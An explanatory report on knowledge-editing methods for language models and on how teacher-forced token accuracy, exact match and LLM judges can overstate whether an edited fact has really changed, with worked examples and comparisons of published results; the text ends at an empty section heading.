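# Why standard scores for knowledge edits can overstate how much a language model's stored fact has changed

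## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is a set of techniques for changing how a trained language model answers a particular factual question, usually because its answer was wrong from the start or has gone out of date. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so researchers look for a small change that installs the new answer and leaves everything else as it was. Papers report success rates near 100%, but other tests of the same edited models give much lower figures, partly because the tests differ in what they count as a changed fact.

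### How a model holds a fact

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token (often the most probable one), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed unless someone changes them.

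A language model's knowledge is opaque and spread over a large number of weights, not stored as a list of facts. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) started from this observation and defined knowledge editing as a task. For practical purposes, a stored fact is a tendency to give a particular answer. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a model that reads "The Space Needle is located in the city of" reliably continues with "Seattle". It is harder to say how wide a range of prompts this tendency must cover before it counts as knowledge or belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) treats consistency under paraphrase as one thing to check. A model that gave "Seattle" for one wording and "Portland" for another would have a tendency to complete a particular sentence, but it would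 hardly know where the Space Needle is.

### The edit and its three goals

An edit starts with a question and the answer that the model should give from now on. The running example here comes from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which mainly uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. The question is "What is the name of the person who discovered 14 Irene?" The British astronomer John Russell Hind discovered this asteroid in 1851. The model's old answer was "Aubert", and the new answer is "John Russell Hind". In the notation of *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for edited models, the edit keeps the subject (14 Irene) and the relation (discoverer) and changes the object (Aubert → John Russell Hind).

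In this case, the old answer, "Aubert", was not part of a coherent account of the asteroid 14 Irene. When Gu and colleagues had the model write a passage supporting that answer, it wrote a college reminiscence in which 14 Irene is a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years.

Researchers ask three things of an edit, under names that vary from paper to paper.

- **Efficacy**, or reliability: the model gives the new answer to the edited question.
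- **Generalization**: it also gives the new answer to paraphrases, such as "Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene?"
- **Specificity**, or locality: its answers to unrelated questions stay as they were.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates all three with one example. After an edit to the model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the model should also answer "Who is the UK PM?" correctly, and its answer about which team Messi plays for should not change.

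Specificity is the hardest of these to define. Mitchell and colleagues define it by how far the model's whole probability distribution shifts on unrelated inputs. Gu and colleagues define it as keeping the original prediction, yet their unedited model scores only 38.21% on one version of the test. An unedited model would score 100% against its own predictions, so that version must use the dataset's answers as the reference. The choice of unrelated questions matters too. Meng and colleagues point out that random ones seldom reveal damage, because an edit's unintended changes are most likely to affect neighbouring subjects (here, other asteroids).

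### How editors work

An editor is a method for making edits. Locate-then-edit methods start with a hypothesis about where in the network a fact is stored. The models discussed here are transformers, which give each token a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector twice. Attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately.

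Meng and colleagues looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which tends to make the model answer incorrectly. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one hidden state to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came through the feed-forward networks, and little through attention.

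That suggests intervening at a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network, at the last token of "14 Irene". The layer's output matrix W maps a vector k to a vector v = Wk. Meng and colleagues interpret W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that encodes what the model can recall about that subject. Their editor, ROME, works in three steps.

First it computes the key. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "14 Irene" and averages the vectors that reach W at the last token, which gives k\*. Next it looks for a value. With all weights frozen, gradient descent searches for a vector v\* that, in place of W's normal output at that token, makes "John Russell Hind" a probable continuation of the prompt. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "14 Irene is a" close to what they were. Finally it rewrites the matrix:

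Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and the update uses it to limit changes to the values those keys retrieve. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*. After the edit, the key for 14 Irene retrieves the value that leads to Hind.

Later editors in the family vary this recipe. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write the general objective as a search for the change Δ that minimizes

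Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖ + λ Σⱼ ‖(W + Δ)kⱼ − mⱼ‖

where i runs over the facts to edit, j runs over a sample of facts to preserve, m is the target output (ROME's v), and λ sets the balance between the two. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and its successor MEMIT share this aim. ROME insists that the new key map exactly to the new value, while MEMIT settles for the least-squares fit. The looser condition lets MEMIT write many facts in one update, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced it, reports edits in sets 100 times larger than other approaches could handle.

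*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) drops the preservation term and protects old facts by projecting the weight change. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of the facts to preserve, the method multiplies the change Δ by a projection P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same. This protection depends on how well K₀ represents the facts to preserve. In practice, K₀ comes from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, and the projection is approximate.

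None of these objectives includes "Aubert". They reward an output that leads to the new answer at one token position, and Liu and colleagues argue that an editor can therefore tie the subject to the answer while the rest of the sentence has little effect. The association also runs in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that, with ROME, answering a question that starts from Hind and asks for the asteroid would require a separate edit.

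A learned update network, or hypernetwork, is a second neural network that takes the gradient from an ordinary training step on the new answer and turns it into a more targeted weight change. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents RLEdit, which trains such a network by reinforcement learning over whole sequences of edits. The reward falls when the edited model fails to give the new answer, loses recent edits, changes its outputs on unrelated inputs or undergoes a large weight change. Gu and colleagues summarize RLEdit as treating each weight update as an action guided by rewards. That is accurate for training, when the rewards shape the hypernetwork, but the trained hypernetwork produces updates without them.

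The 2026 paper's summary of UltraEdit does not match the method's own paper, although the two papers share their first two authors. The 2026 paper lists UltraEdit among the meta-learning editors and credits it with "lightweight controller modules". According to *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the method trains no extra network. It records a hidden state and a gradient at the answer's position, rescales both with running averages over all edits so far, and solves one least-squares problem for the weight change. The method is mathematically close to MEMIT, but it doesn't need to find the subject in the question.

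External memories, such as GRACE, store new answers outside the original weights and look them up when a matching question arrives. They fall outside this report's definition of an edit, and Gu and colleagues exclude them from their 2026 tests for the same reason. Finetuning continues ordinary training on the new answer. It tends to overfit on a single example. One variant, synthetic document finetuning, instead trains on many generated documents that treat the new fact as true.

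### One edit or thousands

Some experiments apply each edit to a fresh copy of the original model. In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, each edit is applied to a model that already contains the earlier ones. This is closer to practical use and much harder, because each edit can disturb those before it. Li and colleagues observe that older hypernetworks fail after about 100 edits because they were trained to update the original model, which the earlier edits have changed. AlphaEdit addresses the same problem by adding a term that penalizes disturbance to the keys of earlier edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editors, mostly older ones, on models that wrote their answers freely, and found average success of roughly 10% after only 1,000 sequential edits.

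### The test questions and the unedited baseline

ZsRE is one of three datasets that recur in this literature. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, built it to train systems that extract facts from sentences. They took relations from the Wikidata knowledge base, had crowd workers write question templates ("Where did x graduate from?") and ended with over 30 million examples across 120 relations. De Cao and colleagues turned it into an editing test four years later. They used the model's runner-up predictions as the new answers, so each edit promoted an answer to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability. Levy and colleagues' account of ZsRE's construction rules out Gu and colleagues' claim that it came from Natural Questions, a different collection. The confusion may have arisen because some of Mitchell and colleagues'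 experiments took their unrelated questions from Natural Questions.

Meng and colleagues made CounterFact because they suspected that such edits were too easy. For each of its 21,919 records, an editor must install a false statement, for instance that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. Before the edit, the false statements have low scores compared with the true ones. Each record also has prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the model should still give the true answer after the edit. Yang and colleagues returned to correcting mistakes with QAEdit, which has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections. One example is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola).

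A model may answer some of these questions correctly before anyone edits it, so Yang and colleagues test each model only on the QAEdit questions it got wrong. For Llama-3-8b, that left 10,467 questions, a little over half. Many other studies don't filter their questions this way, and their scores mean little without an unedited baseline, the original model's score on the same test. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline for Llama2-7B in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* and found 37.49% on ZsRE and 61.35% on another common dataset, WikiBio. After one form of finetuning, the model scored 53.82% on ZsRE, a net gain of 16 points. Huang and colleagues also built a new test from questions that each model had verifiably answered wrongly. On this test, a different finetuning method that had scored nearly 100% on the older datasets scored only about 60% on two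 of the three models.

The baseline also depends on the scoring method. Gu and colleagues' unedited model gets 45.74% on their ZsRE questions by one measure, 34.00% by another and 18.10% by the strictest. Even the lowest figure is puzzling, since they kept only questions for which the model's old answer differed from the new one. The most likely explanation is that the model answers differently under different prompts, in which case "the old answer" depends partly on the prompt. The baseline on CounterFact is lower by design. Fang and colleagues report 7.85% for an unedited Llama 3 model on CounterFact, compared with 36.99% on ZsRE.

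### What "the fact has changed" can mean

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 open problems for the field, some of which concern whether language models have editable beliefs at all. Without settling that question, we can still distinguish three things that an experimenter can observe.

The most direct evidence of an edit is what the model writes. When asked who discovered 14 Irene, the edited model answers "John Russell Hind". Efficacy scores measure this or something close to it. De Cao and colleagues defined editing as making the model "prefer" the new answer, meaning that this answer ranks first when the model is asked the plain question without being shown alternatives.

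A separate observation is which answer the model picks when the question offers both "Aubert" and "John Russell Hind". An edited model can write Hind's name and still pick Aubert. Gu and colleagues call this combination surface compliance.

Editing a fact can also mean changing what the model relies on in other tasks. If Hind discovered the asteroid, its discoverer was British, and a model that had absorbed the edit would use that fact even when the prompt doesn't name him. *MQuAKE* criticizes earlier evaluations for checking only whether the model recalls the new fact and leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Huang and colleagues give a typical test in which an edit makes Jakub Pachocki the chief scientist of OpenAI in place of Ilya Sutskever. The model's answer to where the chief scientist was born should then change from Russia to Poland.

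## Token accuracy under teacher forcing

Most of the near-perfect success rates in the editing literature are token accuracies. To compute one, researchers feed the edited model the question and the new answer together, rather than having it write an answer itself. They then check whether the model would have predicted each token of the new answer from the correct tokens before it. Supplying the correct earlier tokens is called teacher forcing.

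### The formula and a worked example

Let x be the question and y₁, …, yₘ the tokens of the new answer. At position t, the model's prediction is the token with the highest probability given the question and the correct tokens before t:

ŷₜ = argmaxᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Token accuracy is the share of positions at which this prediction is right:

accuracy = (1/m) Σₜ 1[ŷₜ = yₜ]

The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) defines the score this way and uses its average for both reliability and generalization.

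An example from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, shows how most tokens can be counted as correct even when an edit fails. The question is "Where does Watts Humphrey work?", the old answer is "Illinois Institute of Technology" and the new answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Here, each word is treated as one token, and the edited model is assumed to still start with "Illinois".

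| Position | Text the model receives | Its prediction | Correct token | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Illinois | Massachusetts | 0 |
| 2 | the question + "Massachusetts" | Institute | Institute | 1 |
| 3 | the question + "Massachusetts Institute" | of | of | 1 |
| 4 | the question + "Massachusetts Institute of" | Technology | Technology | 1 |

The token accuracy is 75%. Without teacher forcing, the model would write "Illinois Institute of Technology", which scores 0 on exact match. The last three predictions require no knowledge of Humphrey, since "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" whatever the question.

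Here the two answers share their last three words, so comparing the model's own output word by word would also give 75%. Teacher forcing can give credit even when the answers share no words. A model that would write "Aubert" when asked about 14 Irene gets no credit for that answer, but after the supplied token "John" it may still predict "Russell" and get credit for that token.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scoring leaks both the content and the length of the reference answer. The content leaks because the model is given the correct preceding tokens at each step, even after it has predicted one wrongly. The length leaks because the test ends at position m, so anything the model would have written next doesn't affect the score. A model that would name Hind and then ramble for a paragraph still gets 100%.

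The content leak can raise the score of an imperfect answer, but it cannot make that score perfect. Suppose the model predicts every token of the new answer correctly when given the correct prefix. Its most probable first token is then y₁. If it generated the answer itself, always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding), it would start with y₁ and have the same context at position 2. The same argument applies at each later position, so greedy generation must begin with the whole new answer.

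This also limits how many answers can contain an error. An answer of m tokens with any error loses at least 1/m of its credit. If no answer has more than five tokens and the average accuracy is 98.5%, at most 5 × 1.5% = 7.5% of the answers contain an error. Jeong and colleagues measured both scores for their own editor after 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On answers of more than one token, token accuracy was 99.85%, and 99.61% of the answers were correct at every position.

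A one-token answer has no earlier tokens for teacher forcing to leak. In the samples that Jeong and colleagues used, 77.1% of the ZsRE answers had more than one token, compared with 1.3% of the CounterFact answers. The content leak is therefore mostly a problem for ZsRE and similar datasets, while the length leak affects both ZsRE and CounterFact.

### What a model scores without knowing the answer

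Liu and colleagues measured an unedited model's token accuracy on questions it answers incorrectly. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 of the ZsRE questions that researchers use to test specificity, and used GPT-5-nano to compare its responses with the dataset's answers. Its responses matched the dataset's answers on about 33% of the questions. On the rest, the model's token accuracy was 37.6%, although it never got a whole answer right under strict matching.

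On the questions that the model could answer, its token accuracy was 40.6%, only three points higher, and strict matching gave just 0.5%. The likely reason is that the model seldom starts its response with the bare answer. It may begin with "The" or repeat part of the question, so the first token is marked wrong even when the model can answer the question.

An unedited model gets credit for false answers too. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) includes a ZsRE edit that installs "Java" as the language used to write the software library OpenCV. Before any edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a token accuracy of 33.1% on the new ZsRE answers and 43.8% on the original ones. Answer length probably also explains part of the difference between datasets. Jeong and colleagues report 26.00% for an unedited Llama 3 model on ZsRE and 0.87% on CounterFact,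 where the model almost never has an answer prefix to help it. CounterFact's deliberately improbable answers must account for some of this gap.

Editing can even raise token accuracy on questions unrelated to the edits. When Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 ZsRE edits at its usual setting, token accuracy on such questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%. Yet the model's most probable next token after the question stayed the same in only 43.6% of cases. One plausible explanation is that the edits trained the model to give a short answer straight away. If so, some of the gain on the edited questions may also come from this change of format.

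### How the score entered editing research

Teacher forcing began as a way to train models, as Gu and colleagues note. A model in training learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens that actually precede it. Finetuning on a new answer works the same way, and minimizes

−(1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Token accuracy depends on these same probabilities. A token with a probability above one half is always the most probable one, so accuracy reaches 100% once finetuning has pushed every answer token above one half. Testing on the edited question then only confirms that the training worked.

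Teacher forcing also takes less compute than free generation. A single pass through the model gives predictions for every position, whereas free generation needs a new pass for each token. Ikram and colleagues say this is why earlier papers relied on teacher forcing.

Yang and colleagues based their description of the standard procedure on a 2023 overview of the field by Yao and colleagues and the 2024 paper that introduced WISE, an editor with an added memory. EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that contains many editors and code to evaluate them, helped make the procedure routine. Jeong and colleagues took their scoring protocol and most of the competing editors from it. Gu and colleagues list the papers on AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit among those that use teacher forcing for evaluation.

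Papers sometimes report token accuracy under another name. Gu and colleagues head a column "Exact Match w/ TF", but it almost certainly reports an average over tokens. The unedited model scores 45.74% in that column on 1,000 questions, and the share of 1,000 questions answered correctly would have to be a multiple of 0.1%.

### Six editors in a more realistic test

Yang and colleagues tested whether the high scores would persist in ordinary question answering by scoring the same edited models in two ways. The conventional test gave the model the bare question, used teacher forcing, limited the output to the length of the reference answer and measured token accuracy. In the realistic test, the prompt began with "Please answer the question:" and the model wrote freely until it reached a stopping point, such as a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answer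 correct or incorrect.

They tested six editors: ROME (in a corrected version), MEMIT, the hypernetwork MEND from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, the memory-based GRACE and WISE, and FT-M, which finetunes a small part of the network on the full new answer. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND does not work with Llama-3-8b's architecture, which left 17 combinations of editor and model. The questions came from ZsRE and CounterFact, with 10,000 records each, and from QAEdit. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the original model.

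Average reliability fell from 95.6% in the conventional test to 38.9% in the realistic one on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The dataset therefore mattered much less than the test. (The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is the QAEdit average for Llama-2 alone.) For paraphrased QAEdit questions, the average fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

These averages include GRACE and WISE, which did far worse than the others. On QAEdit, GRACE never exceeded 1.8% in the realistic test, and WISE reached 21.6% at best. When both are excluded, average reliability still falls from 94.3% to 56.4% in the realistic test, which means that more than two in five edits failed. The 56.4% average is more relevant to edits that change a model's own weights. The best result on QAEdit was 69.1%, for ROME on Llama-3-8b.

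GRACE happens to provide a useful baseline, because the original model answers whenever a question fails to trigger the added memory. On paraphrased QAEdit questions, GRACE had a token accuracy of 37% to 42%, depending on the model, but a realistic score of only 8% to 10%. Most of that token accuracy probably comes from the supplied prefixes and would also appear in the unedited models. With Llama-3-8b, nearly every CounterFact answer is a single token, and GRACE's token accuracy on paraphrased questions was 0.8%, almost the same as the figure Jeong and colleagues report for unedited Llama 3.

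### Changing one part of the test at a time

The two tests differ in four ways, and Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons to separate the effects of these differences. They used Llama-3-8b, 3,000 random QAEdit questions and five of the editors. In the table below, each step from left to right changes one part of the test, and each editor has a row for each prompt. The first three columns of scores are for output cut off at the length of the new answer.

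| Editor | Prompt | Teacher forcing, token accuracy | Free generation, token accuracy | Free generation, judge | Free generation, judge, natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | bare | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.2% |
| FT-M | instruction | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | bare | 98.5% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| ROME | instruction | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | bare | 96.5% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 46.1% |
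| MEMIT | instruction | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| GRACE | bare | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 30.1% |
| GRACE | instruction | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | bare | 90.8% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 4.6% |
| WISE | instruction | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

With everything else unchanged, adding the instruction to the prompt lowers the scores of FT-M, ROME, MEMIT and WISE by 5 to 7 points, and that of GRACE by almost 59. The instruction doesn't change what the question means, and Yang and colleagues note that instructions of this kind usually help the original Llama-3-8b. The drop indicates that the edits depend to some extent on the exact wording used to make them.

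On the bare prompt, switching from teacher forcing to free generation barely lowers strong editors' scores. ROME drops from 98.5% to 96.7%, and FT-M stays at 100%. This is expected, because a model that gets nearly every token right seldom needs the correct prefix that teacher forcing supplies. Errors are more common when the prompt includes the instruction, so the prefix matters more. With the instruction, the switch lowers ROME's score by 8 points, FT-M's by 14 and WISE's by 25. GRACE falls from 41.2% to 3.6%, so nearly all of its remaining token accuracy depended on the supplied tokens.

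Unlike token accuracy, a judge that marks whole answers gives no partial credit. With the output still cut at the reference length, replacing token accuracy with the judge lowers scores by at most 6.5 points on the bare prompt and 11 points with the instruction. The drop tends to be larger for editors that were already making more mistakes.

Letting the model write until it stops, instead of truncating its output, lowers scores far more with the bare prompt than with the instruction. FT-M falls from 100% to 20.2% and ROME from 95.4% to 47.8% with the bare prompt, while both lose between 22 and 23 points with the instruction. The instruction lowers scores when the software truncates the output, but raises them for every editor except GRACE when the model stops on its own. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model ending its answers more cleanly.

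The drop in score from removing teacher forcing depends on which other parts of the evaluation have already been changed, so no single figure measures it. When the instruction is added first, FT-M loses 47 points: 6 from the change of prompt, 14 from free generation, 5 from the judge and 22 from natural stopping. The paper's abstract singles out teacher forcing as a key problem, but for the editors that work reasonably well, its tables point more to truncation.

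### When the model does not stop

Yang and colleagues give examples of the output that truncation had hidden. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. Another edit was meant to make "Mary Kom" the answer to a question about the Indian parliament. The model gave her name, but then described her as the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. In a third case, the model answered "April 1st" as intended and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

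All three outputs begin with the new answer, and none returns to an old one. The Röntgen answer fails because the judge is instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect. A model that wrote "John Russell Hind John Russell Hind" would fail for the same reason, although the output does not contain "Aubert".

In these cases the model fails to stop after its answer. This matters to anyone who uses the model, and some of the extra text is false, but it does not show that the old fact survives. To show that, the output would have to contain the old answer, or at least something that follows from it. Yang and colleagues sort the extra text into repetition, irrelevant information and incorrect information, but they don't count how often the old answer comes back. We therefore cannot conclude from FT-M's 20.2% that the old fact survived in the other 80% of cases.

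Edited models probably run on after the answer because of how editors work. The finetuning objective that Jeong and colleagues describe computes the loss only on the tokens of the new answer, so it doesn't teach the model to stop after them unless they include an end marker. But editing may not be the only cause. The Mistral-7b in these experiments was a base model, without the further training that teaches a chat model to end its turn after answering. A useful control would be to measure how often each unedited model runs on after an answer it already knows.

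### A thousand edits in sequence

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits to each model. In the realistic test, average reliability was 12.4% for Llama-2, 8.9% for Mistral and 6.5% for Llama-3. FT-M scored much higher than the other editors, at 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9% on the three models. The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average for all methods except FT-M, but the figures in its table average 9.3% only when FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%.

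Token accuracy reflects some of this damage. After 1,000 edits, MEND scored zero in both tests, and ROME's token accuracy was between 3% and 11%. But a model can lose much of its general ability and still predict the few tokens that the test covers. Token accuracy was more misleading for FT-M on Llama-3, where it was still 92.5%, four times the realistic score, while the realistic score on unrelated questions was 0.4%. When Jeong and colleagues used FT-M to make 500 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reliability was 100%, but the model's average on five general benchmarks fell from 54.75 to 22.70.

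Grouping the edits into batches did not solve the problem. No combination of editor and batch size reached 30% after 1,000 edits. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one update, whereas FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because MEMIT works out the change for each fact separately before combining the changes, while FT-M minimizes the average loss over the batch, possibly at the expense of individual facts.

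A smaller experiment tracked the decline as edits accumulated. The researchers divided 100 questions into five batches of 20, used MEMIT to edit them into Llama-3-8b one batch at a time, and retested all earlier batches after each update. The first batch scored well initially, but its score fell sharply as the researchers added more edits. Later batches scored worse from the start, so the model was becoming harder to edit as well as losing old edits.

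### What papers report in 2026

Some recent papers have made free generation a main score. Ikram and colleagues use the realistic protocol for their main results and put the teacher-forced scores in an appendix. They also test each edit with and without a question-and-answer format around the prompt. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their editor scored 80.5% with the format and 57.4% without it, while ordinary finetuning scored 46.8% with it and 9.9% without it.

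Jung and colleagues report both teacher-forced and free-generation scores, and treat free generation as a core metric. On a corrected version of MQuAKE, their editor's reliability on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 93.7% under teacher forcing and 83.0% in free generation. The free-generation test also switched to a chat format, so teacher forcing may not account for the whole gap. The grading of generated answers is lenient, since an output passes if it contains the new answer anywhere within 16 tokens. For paraphrased questions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same editor scored higher in free generation (81.2%) than under teacher forcing (71.6%). Teacher forcing usually inflates scores, but it can also penalize a model that puts a few words before a correct answer.

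Gu and colleagues report both teacher-forced and free-generation scores, and the three editors they test score between 18 and 31 points lower under free generation. *HoReN* (2026) removes only one of the leaks. It lets the edited model write its own answer, but fixes the length at the number of tokens in the new answer and reports token accuracy. In the experiments on Llama-3-8b, truncation hid most of the failures on the bare prompt.

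Other papers still rely mainly on teacher forcing. Liu and colleagues criticize it as a measure of specificity but follow the AlphaEdit paper in measuring efficacy. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that it can overestimate success, but they use it for their main results and put free generation in an appendix. There they test 500 CounterFact edits on a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model after 3,000 edits. LocFT-BF, a finetuning method that updates a single layer, scores 99.8% by exact match. Ikram and colleagues tested what appears to be the same method on the same model and dataset, also after 3,000 edits, and it scored 61.1% with the question-and-answer format and 10.9% without it.

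Both teams let the model write its own answer, so teacher forcing cannot explain a gap of almost 90 points. The gap may come from how they score that answer. Jeong and colleagues cut it at the first full stop or line break and compare the rest with the new answer, while Ikram and colleagues use a judge. The two teams may also have run the editor differently.

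## Exact match and LLM judges

When a model writes its own answer, researchers need a way to decide whether it is correct. Exact match compares the text with the new answer character by character. An LLM judge is a second language model that grades the text. The two methods can give very different scores for the same edited model, and each has errors that matter particularly for edits.

### Comparing strings

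Let g be the generated text and r the reference answer, which for an edit is the new answer. Researchers first cut g at some point, then normalize both strings, and then compare them:

exact match = 1[norm(cut(g)) = norm(r)]

An editor's score is the average over all its edits. Normalization removes differences between answers that should not count. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of automatic graders, ignores capitalization. The grading rules for edited models in *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also ignore surrounding spaces and treat "20" as equal to "twenty" and "USA" as equal to "United States".

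No list of equivalent answers can cover every correct wording. If the listed answer is "John Russell Hind", exact match marks "Hind", "J. R. Hind" and "The astronomer John Hind discovered it" as wrong. This kind of error probably explains much of the difference between the two scores Gu and colleagues report for their unedited model, 18.1% with exact match and 34.0% with a judge. Of 1,000 answers, the judge accepted at least 159 that exact match rejected.

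Where researchers cut the generated text matters as much as how they normalize it. Some cut at the length of the reference answer, some at the first full stop or line break, and some not at all. "John Russell Hind John Russell Hind" passes under the first rule and fails under the other two. Gu and colleagues do not say where they cut the text for exact match, but they almost certainly gave the judge a longer text. After editing with RLEdit, the model scores 72.5% on exact match and only 58.9% with the judge, which should accept any text identical to the reference.

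Contains match, a looser rule, accepts any output that contains the reference answer. It handles full sentences better, but it also accepts outputs that deny the answer, such as "Aubert, not John Russell Hind". The same weakness seems to affect training in *EtCon*, where a second stage after the edit rewards the model for giving the new answer. One edit was meant to change the citizenship of Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football manager, to the United States. Without a separate reward for clean output, the model answered "United States of America, Portugal". Without a reward for consistency, it named the United States and then added a correction in brackets that Santos is Portuguese. In both cases, the model had already concluded in its written reasoning that he was Portuguese. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy reward as an exact comparison after normalization, but that would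 have rejected both outputs, so the check was probably looser in practice.

Exact match can also accept an answer that the model has merely memorized. An edit may train the model to write "John Russell Hind" whenever "14 Irene" appears, whatever the question, and the model would still get a perfect exact-match score on the edited question. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this behavior in three models edited with MEMIT. For example, they changed the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, then asked for his profession. On questions like this, about the same subject but a different relation, the edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. For a small unedited Qwen model, the figure was 12.9%.

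### What a judge receives and returns

A judge takes three inputs, the question q, the reference answer r and the generated text g, and returns a verdict:

v = J(q, r, g), where v is "correct" or "incorrect"

Yang and colleagues published the prompt they gave GPT-4o-mini, and Gu and colleagues reused it. It starts with instructions for the judge to look at a question, a "gold target" and a predicted answer, and to assign one of two grades. The worked examples that follow all use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The correct examples include "sasha and malia obama" and a full sentence that names both daughters, because these answers contain the important information in the target and nothing that contradicts it. The incorrect examples are "Malia", which is incomplete, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which adds a false name, and an answer that keeps repeating the right names.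 The prompt ends with the case to grade and an instruction to reply with a single letter, A or B.

The table below applies these rules to five possible outputs for the question about 14 Irene. The judge's verdicts are those its instructions call for, assuming it sees the whole output. For token accuracy, the table treats each word as a token and assumes greedy decoding from the same prompt.

| Output | Token accuracy | Exact match, whole output | Exact match, cut at first full stop | Judge |
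|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Russell Hind | 100% | 1 | 1 | correct |
| John Russell Hind John Russell Hind | 100% | 0 | 0 | incorrect |
| John Russell Hind. However, that is wrong, and the discoverer was Aubert. | 100% | 0 | 1 | incorrect |
| The astronomer John Hind discovered it. | at most 67% | 0 | 0 | correct |
| Aubert | at most 67% | 0 | 0 | incorrect |

The first three outputs begin with the whole new answer, so their token accuracy must be 100%. The last two begin with a wrong word, so they lose a third of the credit, and the model may or may not predict the rest of the answer correctly from the supplied prefix. Token accuracy and exact match therefore can't be used to reliably distinguish a correct paraphrase from the old answer, but the judge can make that distinction.

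Real models produce outputs like the third one. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AdaLoRA, a finetuning method, to edit a Qwen model to say that cricket was created in Australia. The edited model answered Australia, then wrote that the game was actually created in England. With a Llama 3.1 model, they found such reversals in 4.1% to 29.3% of the edits that had initially seemed to work, depending on the editing method.

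A judge can miss a reversal if it receives only part of the output. The realistic protocol of Yang and colleagues ends the output at a full stop, so their judge would receive only "John Russell Hind" in the third row and mark it correct. *EtCon* gives the judge the complete output, and its prompt includes an example, graded "incorrect", in which the model answers "London" and then says that this is not correct.

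### When the new answer is false

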